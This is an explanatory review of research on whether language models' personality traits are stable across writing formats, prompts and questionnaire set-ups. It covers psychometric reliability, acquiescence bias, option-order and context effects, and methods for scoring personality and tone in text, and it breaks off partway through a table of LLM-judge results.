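# Are language models' personality traits stable across writing formats and audiences, and how far can they be prompted?

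## What it means for a language model to have a stable personality

In psychology, personality means the characteristic differences in how people think, feel and behave. Text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can strike readers as chatty or reserved, kind or brusque, anxious or calm. Researchers use tools from personality psychology to turn these impressions into scores. They then ask whether the scores hold when the same model writes in a different format or for a different audience, and how far instructions can change them.

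A language model's writing can vary with format and audience, and this need not mean that its personality is unstable. Suppose a user asks a model to write about Mr Harris, a baker who died last week, and his bread, as a condolence letter to his widow, a review of the rye loaf his shop still sells, and a note to a child who used to buy buns there. The letter is subdued and careful. The review is brisk, opinionated and a little excitable, and the note uses short words and tells the child that it is all right to be sad. The three texts would score differently for sociability or anxiety, but a competent human writer would produce much the same differences. Better evidence of instability would be a letter that came out tender on one attempt and curt on the next, or a model that wrote warmer reviews but colder letters than other models.

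### Traits and tone

Personality is usually measured with the Big Five, which Noba's *Personality Traits*, an online textbook chapter, describes as the most widely used system of traits. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces the system to 1936, when Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an English dictionary. Later researchers shortened the list, had people rate themselves and their peers on the remaining terms, and repeatedly found the same five clusters.

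| Trait | What it covers | A high scorer | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of a person's mental life | Learns something for the joy of it | Has narrow interests, stays down-to-earth |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, following rules | Double-checks a paper for typing errors | Lets dirty dishes stack up for days |
| Extraversion | Energy, sociability, assertiveness | Walks up to strangers at a party | Keeps quiet when disagreeing |
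| Agreeableness | Trust, modesty, concern for others | Consoles a friend who is upset | Is irritable, rude or manipulative |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension | Gets upset when somebody is angry | Takes it easy and relaxes |

Each trait is a scale on which most people score near the middle. A score on one trait does little to predict the score on another, so a profile needs all five. Some studies reverse the neuroticism scale and report it as emotional stability, so that low neuroticism becomes a high score.

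A trait also differs from a passing state. John and colleagues report that when psychologists asked people what separates the two, people described states as brief and externally caused, and traits as long-lasting and internally caused. People also needed to see a trait more often than a state, and in a wider range of situations, before attributing it to someone, so by that standard a single condolence letter cannot establish a trait.

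A single letter does have an emotional tone. Researchers commonly describe tone using two scales from the psychologist James Russell's model of emotion. Valence runs from pleasant to unpleasant, and arousal from excited or alert down to calm or sleepy, as *There is no happiness in positive affect* and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) set out. An angry review is unpleasant and excited, a sad letter is unpleasant and calm, and a soothing note to a child is pleasant and calm. People have rated thousands of English words on these scales, so tone is fairly easy to score.

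Tone and personality traits are hard to separate, though. Neuroticism partly means feeling bad often, so a scorer who treats sad words as a sign of it will rate any model that writes a eulogy as neurotic.

### Self-description, text and behaviour

"This model is agreeable" can mean three things. It can refer to a self-report score. For example, a researcher can have the model rate, from 1 to 5, its agreement with "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone", a statement from the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that John and colleagues reprint. It can also refer to expressed personality, which is what a reader or a scoring program infers from the letter to the widow. Or it can refer to what the model does when its choice matters. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had models answer a moral dilemma, then showed them the same dilemma with a user's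 contrary opinion attached, and counted how often they switched sides.

A model's self-ratings, writing style and behaviour may not agree. A model can rate itself as kind but write curtly, and it can resist pressure whether its writing is curt or warm. Han and colleagues found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly across the 12 models they tested for this. Stable self-report scores therefore don't establish that a model's letters are stable, and findings about its letters don't establish whether it gives in to pressure.

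### Runs, rewordings and contexts

A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt produces different text each time. A personality trait is stable across repeated runs if those texts get similar scores for it; if they don't, a single score mostly reflects chance.

A personality score is stable across rewordings if it stays about the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as replacing "write a letter to his wife" with "write to his widow" or reordering the answer options in a questionnaire. A model can score consistently on repeated runs of each wording but differently from one wording to another, in which case the score reflects the wording as much as the model.

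Stability across contexts concerns changes in format, audience or role, such as writing a letter or a review, addressing a widow or a child, or playing a salesperson or a customer. These changes may well matter, so a difference in scores between contexts is not necessarily a fault. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the score varies between runs and between wordings. A gap of half a point between letters and reviews means little if two runs of the same letter differ by as much.

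A context can also preserve one kind of stability while destroying another. An invented example uses three models, each scored for extraversion from 1 to 5 on its reviews, and two possible sets of scores for their condolence letters.

| | Review | Letter, if all grow quieter | Letter, if the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Model C | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
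| Mean | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

In the middle column, the mean drops by 1.2 points, but A is still the most extraverted model and C the least, so anyone choosing the most extraverted model would pick A from either kind of text. In the last column, the mean is unchanged, but A is no longer the most extraverted, so picking it would be a mistake. Readers of a study that reports only averages would see the harmless change and miss the one that affects their choice.

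Psychologists use "rank-order stability" to mean that individuals keep the same order relative to one another on a trait, and "ipsative stability" to mean that the scores within one individual keep the same order, as when a model always comes out more agreeable than extraverted. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied both ideas to 21 models, measuring personal values such as tradition and benevolence rather than personality traits. Each model had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, and then answered a values questionnaire.

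When given no character to play, the steadiest model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, ranked its own values similarly from topic to topic, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. When it played 60 characters from Tolkien, the order of the characters on a given value had a correlation of only 0.43 between topics, the highest of any model. A conversation about chess, for example, could change which characters cared most about tradition. These models are old, and the figures should not be applied to current ones, but they show that a model can have a stable profile of its own without keeping the differences between its characters stable.

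### How people vary

It would be unfair to expect models to be more consistent than people. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that measured the same people in different situations and found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. With correlations this low, the most talkative person at a party is often not the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that broad traits were of little use, and the argument that followed became known as the person-situation debate.

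In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson argued that both sides of the debate were right. In the kind of study he describes, participants rate how extraverted or agreeable their current behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 7, several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than average ratings varied between people. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), differences between people typically account for only 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in such ratings. But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings by week, the averages for one week correlated at about .9 with those for another.

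Averaging is enough to reconcile the two results. If any two single reports from a person correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the correlation between two averages of *k* reports each as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at .3 and *k* at 21, which is three reports a day for a week, that correlation is .9. The same applies to models. Comparing a model's disposition in letters with its disposition in reviews takes many of each, because a single letter and a single review show only how it wrote on two occasions.

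Whole Trait Theory, which Fleeson developed with Eranda Jayawickreme, defines a trait in two parts. The descriptive part is a distribution of momentary states. An extravert spends time at every level of extraversion, including the quiet ones, and differs from an introvert in where the distribution is centred. The explanatory part is whatever produces those states. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Dynamics*, list goals, beliefs, identities and the person's reading of the situation. A shy teacher who becomes talkative in class because the lesson demands it has not changed personality, since the same goals would make the teacher talkative again in next week's class and quiet at the staff party.

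The theory allows a good deal of variation, but not all of it. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) expresses the basic idea as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where Y is behaviour, τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation and ε is noise. In the middle column of the invented example above, s(X) is −1.2 for every model because condolence letters are quieter than reviews, so the figure describes letters more than it describes any model. In the last column, s(X) differs by model, at −0.8 for A, zero for B and +0.8 for C. If those responses recurred with every new batch of letters, they would be part of what distinguishes the models, just as growing louder under pressure distinguishes some people. They would be noise if they changed with each batch, and no theory of traits would count them as part of a personality.

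### An average without a life behind it

Researchers, among them Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, have begun to apply this theory to language models. An obvious objection is that a person's average reflects a personal history, which a model lacks. The shy teacher remembers last week's lesson, has a reputation among the pupils and will have to live with whatever happens in class today. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) makes this point about questionnaire answers, each of which a model produces from learned associations and cues in the prompt, "without an enduring individual history that constrains answers across traits".

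Carpi and De Vincenzo compared 111 Italian students with GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The model answered 150 times as an unspecified Italian student and 150 times as particular students, each with an age, a field of study and a housing situation. Its answers varied less than the students' did. The correlations among its five traits matched the human pattern only modestly for the unspecified student (*r* = 0.37) and hardly at all for the particular ones (*r* = 0.08). This is good evidence of a mismatch but weaker evidence that the missing history causes it. Carpi and De Vincenzo offer that explanation but did not test it, and a model imitating strangers may behave differently from a model answering as itself.

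*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) extends the objection to ordinary conversation. One set of model weights serves many conversations at once. It argues that the character a user sees can persist simply because chat software outside the model supplies the earlier dialogue and any stored memories.

The descriptive side of Whole Trait Theory still applies to language models, but the explanatory side does not carry over so easily. With enough texts, anyone can check whether a model's letters centre on the same level of agreeableness from one week to the next. Explanation is harder. Knowing that the teacher talks because the lesson demands it lets a colleague guess how the teacher will behave at a parents' evening. A model may show the same spread of states for different reasons, so its behaviour in letters and reviews is a poor guide to its behaviour in, say, a negotiation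 until someone has tested it there.

A language model has training in place of a life history. A base model learns to predict the next word in text of every kind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adopts an account from Marks and colleagues in which simulating the sort of person who would have written the text is an effective way to do that. Instruction tuning trains the same network further, typically on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies, until it answers by default as one character, the helpful assistant.

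Han and colleagues measured how tuning affects self-reports by comparing the base and tuned versions of six small open models. The tuned versions scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism, with no reliable difference in extraversion or conscientiousness. Their scores also varied less on every Big Five trait except agreeableness when the researchers repeated the questions.

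Tuning makes the assistant a language model's usual character without removing the others. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a role to play and then asked whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both a large language model and an engineer. When they steered it away from the assistant character, it denied being a large language model.

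## Giving a model a personality questionnaire

Researchers get a self-report score by asking a model to rate how well each of a list of short statements, called items, describes it, and then averaging the ratings. This takes a few hundred prompts. Researchers also have to make choices that seem minor, such as whether "very accurate" comes first or last among the answers, and some of these can change a model's score by a point or more on a five-point scale.

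### From items to a score

Most studies use one of two questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each Big Five trait, and respondents rate how accurately each item describes them from 1 to 5. The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, has 44 items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The BFI is quicker to run, but the IPIP-NEO averages over more items per trait and covers narrower components of each, such as assertiveness and cheerfulness within extraversion.

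The researcher then decides whether to present the items separately or together. If each item goes in a fresh conversation, no answer can depend on an earlier one. Presenting the items together, either in one prompt or one after another in the same conversation, is closer to how a person fills in a form.

A researcher can take the rating from the model's text or from its answer probabilities. With text, the prompt requests a single digit and a program reads it. Some models refuse. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, report that safety training stopped PaLM and GPT-4 from answering at all. The other method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next word before producing one. The researcher looks up the probabilities of "1" to "5" at the point where the answer should start, then takes the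 most likely digit or keeps all five probabilities to show how evenly they were spread. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, use this method but warn that the probabilities can disagree with what the same model writes. Users see only what the model writes, so text is the safer choice for judging a product.

Some items describe the low end of the trait, so the researcher flips those ratings before averaging all the ratings into a score. On a five-point scale, the flipped rating is 6 minus the original. Here are four invented items for extraversion.

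| Item | Direction | Model's rating | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I strike up conversations in queues | Forward | 4 | 4 |
| I get a quiet room talking | Forward | 5 | 5 |
| I let other people do the talking | Reversed | 2 | 4 |
| I leave parties early | Reversed | 3 | 3 |

The scored ratings add up to 16, so the model's extraversion is 4.0.

Reversed items guard against a respondent who agrees with everything. If a model answers 4 to all four items, its answers contradict each other. Flipping the reversed items turns the ratings into 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. If the questionnaire had contained only forward items, the same tendency to agree would have produced an average of 4.0, and the model would have looked sociable.

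Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into a check for bias towards agreement. In the table, the forward items average 4.5 and the reversed items, before flipping, average 2.5. The trait score is the midpoint of 3 plus half the difference between those averages, which gives 4.0. The bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint, which gives 0.5, so the model's answers lean half a point towards agreement whatever the statement.

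Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. People who rated the forward items high tended to rate the reversed ones low, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed it worried about things also tended to agree it kept its cool. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. The researchers estimated that this bias towards rating items alike, whatever they say, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

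The ten commercial models in the sample were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than an average person. Because the IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of forward and reversed items, most of this bias cancels out of the final scores, which cluster near the midpoint on every trait for most models. On a questionnaire with few reversed items, the bias would not cancel, and a comparison of two models could mostly reflect how readily each agrees with the items.

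### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable, in the sense most of these studies use, if its items hang together. Respondents who claim to strike up conversations in queues should also claim to get quiet rooms talking. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σσ*ᵢ*² / σ*ₓ*²)

Here *k* is the number of items, σ*ᵢ*² is the variance of the answers to item *i* across respondents, and σ*ₓ*² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If four items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the four item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger than that sum. For example, if each item has a variance of 1 and each pair correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 10, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10), or 0.8.

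Researchers usually call an alpha of 0.7 acceptable and 0.9 excellent. A long test can have a high alpha even when its items are only weakly related. For example, sixty items that correlate at only 0.1 with one another have an alpha of 0.87. Alpha can fall below zero when items that should agree correlate negatively.

Alpha describes a group of respondents and is calculated from the variation between them. A single set of answers from one model has no such variation, so alpha can't be calculated from it. Anyone who reports an alpha for a language model must have found or created a group of respondents.

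A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Forty spelling questions would have a high alpha and be useless as a test of extraversion. Psychologists look for three sorts of evidence that a test measures what its name promises:

- Convergent validity means that scores agree with another test of the same trait, as when IPIP-NEO extraversion correlates with BFI extraversion.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree much less with tests of other traits. Without this check, a model that rated some characters wonderful on everything and others dreadful on everything would pass for a good measure of extraversion.
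- Criterion validity means that scores correlate with outside measures that go with the trait in people. Extraverts report more cheerful moods, for example, and agreeable people report less aggression.

### Fifty biographies, 1,250 profiles

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ran all of these checks on 18 models. To simulate a group of respondents with each model, they put a short biography before every item. One begins: "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." They combined 50 biographies with five phrases for introducing an item and five wordings of the answer scale, for a total of 1,250 simulated profiles. They gave each profile both personality questionnaires and 11 scales covering mood, aggression, values and creativity, one item at a time, which produced 523,750 answers per model. They read the PaLM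 models' answers from probabilities and restricted the other models to the permitted options.

They required the two questionnaires' scores on the same trait to correlate at 0.60 or higher. This correlation also had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The table gives the results for seven of the models, averaged over the five traits. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a network learns in training.

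| Model | Instruction-tuned | Correlation, same trait | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Base models failed completely. Their scores on one questionnaire did not predict their scores on the other, and PaLM 62B's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Among tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two questionnaires agreed well, but its scores on different traits also moved together too much to count as separate measurements. Flan-PaLM 540B passed every test, with alphas of 0.95 or more, and its scores correlated with the outside measures much as people's do. For example, profiles that scored high on conscientiousness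 also tended to value achievement, with a correlation of 0.74.

The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025) as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Its abstract, like the preprint's, limits the claim of reliability and validity to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

The biographies supplied most of the variation that the statistics needed. The results show that a large tuned model, given a character, will answer two questionnaires as recognisably the same character, but not what the model is like with no biography in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues object that this method resembles asking one person to impersonate many people, testing each impersonation, and declaring the test valid for that person.

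The 1,250 profiles also represent only 50 characters, each worded in 25 ways, and some of the characters are near copies of each other. Two of the biographies use almost the same sentences to describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer.

The objection seems right that the study isn't evidence of a default personality, but the study did show that the best tuned models could keep a character consistent between two questionnaires, while base models could not. Prompting a personality requires that ability, so the other half of the study, on shaping traits by prompt, depends on it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. Across 11 models, the BFI had average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86, about the human level, when personas supplied the variation. Reliability was worse when only parameter settings varied.

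The alternative is to treat each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did with 56 models. This is much closer to sampling a real population, and most of the differences they found between models turned out to be bias.

### Changing the set-up

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT the IPIP-NEO using each of three prompts that earlier researchers had used for personality tests. The first prompt listed lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The second listed numbered options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The third called for a number from 1 for agree to 5 for disagree. ChatGPT's extraversion scores were 4.57, 3.22 and 2.47, respectively. When they reversed the scale in the third prompt, so that 5 meant agree, the score rose from 2.47 to 3.60.

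They ran 30 statistical comparisons between prompts for each model. Scores differed significantly in 29 of them for ChatGPT and in 19 for Llama 2 70B, the steadiest of the four models. ChatGPT's five traits also moved together. Between the first prompt and the third, neuroticism fell from 4.27 to 2.52, and extraversion and conscientiousness fell too. That looks more like a tendency to pick certain answers than a change in personality. Serapio-García and colleagues could not have detected this problem with their five wordings of the answer scale, because on both personality tests all five ran from 1 for disagreement to 5 for agreement.

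Results from ChatGPT in 2023 are a poor guide to current models, and later evidence on option order is mixed. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on six sets of questions, including surveys of values and political attitudes. The average consistency of the answers was 0.41 when the order of the options changed, compared with about 0.80 when the labels or layout changed. But *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes that tested models including Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, found that reversing the options moved scores on its normalised scales by only 0.03 on average. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over models, so this is stronger evidence that the overall mean is stable than that any one model is. A tester can check a particular model by running the questionnaire with the options in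 both orders.

Other details of the prompt matter besides option order. Schwager and colleagues gave the BFI to 13 small open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, and varied the prompt in ways that should have made no difference, using five versions each of the instruction, the item, the persona description and the answer symbols (1 to 5, I to V, A to E and so on). Switching between two equivalent prompts moved a model's distribution of answers by half a point to a full point on average. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the persona. For some items, even at 14 billion parameters, these changes together explained more of the variation in answers than switching to a different persona.

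The number of items in a prompt can also change the scores. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave GPT-4 a 100-item questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When they raised the batch size from one item to twenty, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Scores on the five traits moved by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, always towards the answer people tend to admire. Every model they tested did this to some degree, though Claude 3 Opus's scores moved about half as far as GPT-4's when the batch size went from one item to ten.

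They attribute the shift to models recognising a personality test. GPT-4 could identify the source of five randomly chosen items more than 90 per cent of the time. Stronger evidence is that when the prompt stated that the items came from a personality survey, GPT-4's answers to single items moved about as far as they did in batches of five. A habit of agreeing probably explains part of the shift, because rewriting every item in its reversed form cut it to 0.37 points. If that habit explained all of it, reversing the items would have changed the shift's direction.

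In other studies, prompts that announce a psychological evaluation have probably pushed scores towards the admirable end more than prompts with a single unexplained item have.

### Question order, reasoning and conversation history

The largest test of stability is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, accepted at the AAAI 2026 conference. They collected more than two million answers to the BFI and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. The abstract gives the number of models as 25, but the methods section lists 29. The comparisons by size use 23 of those 29.

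In the main experiment, each model answered the items one after another in a single conversation, and this was repeated with the items in 250 random orders. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero, so differences between runs came from the order. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

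Tosato and colleagues measure variability mainly by the standard deviation of the answers to a single question. A model that answers 4 in nine orderings out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, so that figure does not mean that a typical answer moves from one end of the scale to the other, although some questions will vary more than the average. A trait score on the BFI averages about nine questions, so it would vary by only about 0.1 if the answers varied independently. They may not, since a bad start to a conversation could affect everything after it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", which is a strong conclusion to draw from questionnaires.

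Its tests of possible remedies are more useful. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the answers of models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent, and those of smaller models much less consistent. The large group contained only four models, so the exact threshold means little. Paraphrasing the questions made the large models' answers more variable than reordering alone did, and had no clear effect on the small models. When models reasoned in writing before answering, their answers varied more, and in the GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time, which leads it to a different rating.

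They also replaced items that make little sense for a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. This did not reduce the variability, so the questions' focus on human traits is unlikely to be its main cause.

*CAPE* (Context-Aware Personality Evaluation) found that models generally answered a personality questionnaire more consistently when the earlier questions and answers were kept in the prompt. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire, first with each item in isolation and then with the full history. They repeated it with the answer options in original, reversed and scrambled order. GPT-4-Turbo's score was identical in all three orders on 45 per cent of the items in isolation, and on 91 per cent with the history kept. There were exceptions, and GPT-4-Turbo became less consistent when the instructions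 changed.

Letting the models see their earlier answers also changed their scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each had a fairly consistent personality when answering questions in isolation, but a markedly different one, also fairly consistent, in conversation. Sandhan and colleagues think the model treats its earlier answers as examples to imitate. To test how strong this effect was, they falsified the history so that every earlier answer was C, the neutral option. The models had been choosing C two or three times in 120. With the falsified history, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

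A questionnaire in one long conversation can therefore look consistent because the model is repeating its earlier answers. Presenting items singly avoids this and removes the effect of question order, but most real conversations have a history. Sandhan and colleagues compared the two methods' accuracy by having models play 32 fictional characters whose traits people had rated. Choosing answers at random gave an average error of 8.21. Keeping the history reduced GPT-4-Turbo's average error from 6.67 to 6.42, which is too small a gain to settle which method is more accurate.

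### Reliable in one set-up, unstable across set-ups

One study's finding of alphas above 0.95 is compatible with another's finding that reordering the questions changes the answers, because alpha does not measure whether the average score stays the same. If a new instruction raised every character's extraversion by exactly one point, the variances would not change, and neither would alpha. Salecha and colleagues saw something close to this. Their questionnaire kept alphas above 0.8 on every trait, even though its scores depended on the size of the batch.

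A reliability figure also depends on how different the respondents are. In the simplest model it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = (real variance) / (real variance + noise variance)

Suppose a questionnaire's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a model plays characters whose real scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, reliability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09), or 0.90. If the respondents are instead several assistants whose real scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a reliability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or 0.31, because the assistants are too alike for the questionnaire to distinguish them reliably.

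*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports 20 repetitions of the BFI under fixed settings. GPT-4o averaged 3.15 for extraversion and GPT-5 averaged 3.10, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.37 between repetitions, so these scores don't show which model is more extraverted. For conscientiousness they averaged 4.12 and 4.69, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.16, which is a clear difference in that set-up. Repeating the same prompt more often can't show whether this difference would remain if the answer scale were reversed.

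*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire built specifically for language models. Its reliability was excellent, with alphas of at least 0.93 and correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. But its items came in two formats, direct statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Someone who used the direct statements to choose the warmest or most cautious model would have done no better than chance on the scenarios.

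Some researchers now plan for this. *FATE-5* (2026), a method for controlling Big Five traits, uses one set of questionnaires for training and another for evaluation, and adds a test in dialogue. For someone testing a single model, the easiest precaution is to vary the set-up deliberately. Presenting the BFI's 44 items singly, in two option orders with three instructions and five repetitions, takes 1,320 short prompts. The spread in scores across the six set-ups shows how large a difference between two models must be to deserve notice. Averaging the forward and reversed items separately shows how much of that difference comes from a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

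## Scoring traits and emotional tone in written text

A questionnaire produces only a model's description of itself. To find out how its writing comes across, a researcher has to score the writing. There are four common ways to do it: count words with a program such as LIWC, run a classifier trained on people's writing, have a second language model act as judge, or ask people. Suppose a model has written this about the late Mr Harris's bakery:

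> The shop is dark this morning. Nobody laughs in the queue now. I cried when I saw the empty shelves, and I am afraid of how quiet the street has become. We loved his bread, and we loved him more.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Result for the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | The text | Share of words in each category | Positive emotion 7.5%, negative emotion 5% |
| Trained classifier | The text | Probability that the author is high on a trait | Neuroticism 0.68 |
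| LLM judge | The text and instructions | Ratings, here from 1 to 5 | Neuroticism 4, valence 2, arousal 2 |
| Three human readers | The text and instructions | Ratings, here from 1 to 5 | Neuroticism 2, 3 and 4; valence 1, 2 and 2 |

The percentages come from counting the obvious emotion words by hand, and the other results are invented.

Most studies of these methods use text by human writers and check the scores against the writers' own questionnaire answers. This standard is demanding because people know things about themselves that don't show in a letter. It also doesn't quite suit language models, whose questionnaire answers can change with the order of the options. Agreement with human readers matters more for expressed personality.

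### Counting words

LIWC looks up each word in a built-in dictionary and reports what share of the text falls in each category. One word can count in several categories, as "cried" does in sadness, negative emotion, emotion in general, verbs and past-tense verbs, according to *Personality Assessment from Text for Machine Commonsense Reasoning* (2020). To get a trait score, a researcher needs a formula that weights the categories, usually one estimated from people who supplied both writing and questionnaire answers.

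The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and anyone can see which words produced a score. But it ignores context. The passage has three positive words ("laughs" and "loved" twice) and two negative ones ("cried" and "afraid"), so it scores as more cheerful than sad, even though nobody in it is laughing and the man they loved is dead.

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2022) combined 31 samples totalling 85,724 people. LIWC's categories explained an average of 5.1 per cent of the variation in people's self-reported traits, but 38.5 per cent of the variation in observers' ratings of them. Word counts therefore reflect how people come across much better than how they see themselves, and how a writer comes across is more useful for studying a model.

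The effects were mostly stronger in longer texts. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, Haber (2015) applied a LIWC-based trait formula to people's emails, tweets and workplace posts. A sample needed 4,000 to 5,000 words, far more than one condolence letter contains, to place a person, on average, within 10 percentile points of where all their text placed them.

### Trained classifiers

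A trained classifier learns the link between text and trait from examples. In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) used one built from Reddit discussions. An encoder converts a comment into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model converts the numbers into a probability that the author is high on a trait. A neuroticism score of 0.68 is therefore an estimated 68 per cent chance that the author is high on neuroticism, not a sign that the author is 68 per cent neurotic. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other texts, because 0.5 is not a neutral point. Comments by people averaged 0.51 for neuroticism but 0.31 for agreeableness.

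A classifier can detect phrasing that no dictionary lists, but it is hard to tell which phrasing affected its score. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), a review of classifiers' personality predictions, puts the credible upper limit of their correlation with self-reports at 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. Two questionnaires for the same trait agree much better. Text-based classifiers also did substantially worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on, though still better than chance. A classifier trained on Reddit posts may therefore be less accurate on a model's condolence letters.

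### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, with no training examples. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) told GPT-4o to act as a social psychologist and score the author of a text on each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. The judge can instead fill in a questionnaire as the author would. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) did this in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, using a 60-item test of six traits, which resemble the Big Five with honesty added.

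Language models used as judges handle negations such as "nobody laughs", and the same prompt can also ask them to rate valence and arousal. Their accuracy on traits varies widely with the text. Piastra and Catellani used 2,347 stream-of-consciousness essays by students, and tweets by 294 people. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) used nearly the same essays but had the judge choose only between high and low for each trait. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of seven commercial models, and the average agreed with self-reports better than single models' scores did. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used 518 interviews averaging almost 3,000 words each.

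| Study | Text | Scorer | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piastra and Catellani | Essays | GPT-4o | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Piastra and Catellani | Up to 100 tweets | GPT-4o | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Harbison and Goel | Essays | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought | Seven models, averaged | 0.42, as cited by Wigler and colleagues |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-5 mini | −0.09 to 0.16 |
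| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | −0.14 to 0.72 |
| Wigler and colleagues | Life stories written by GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

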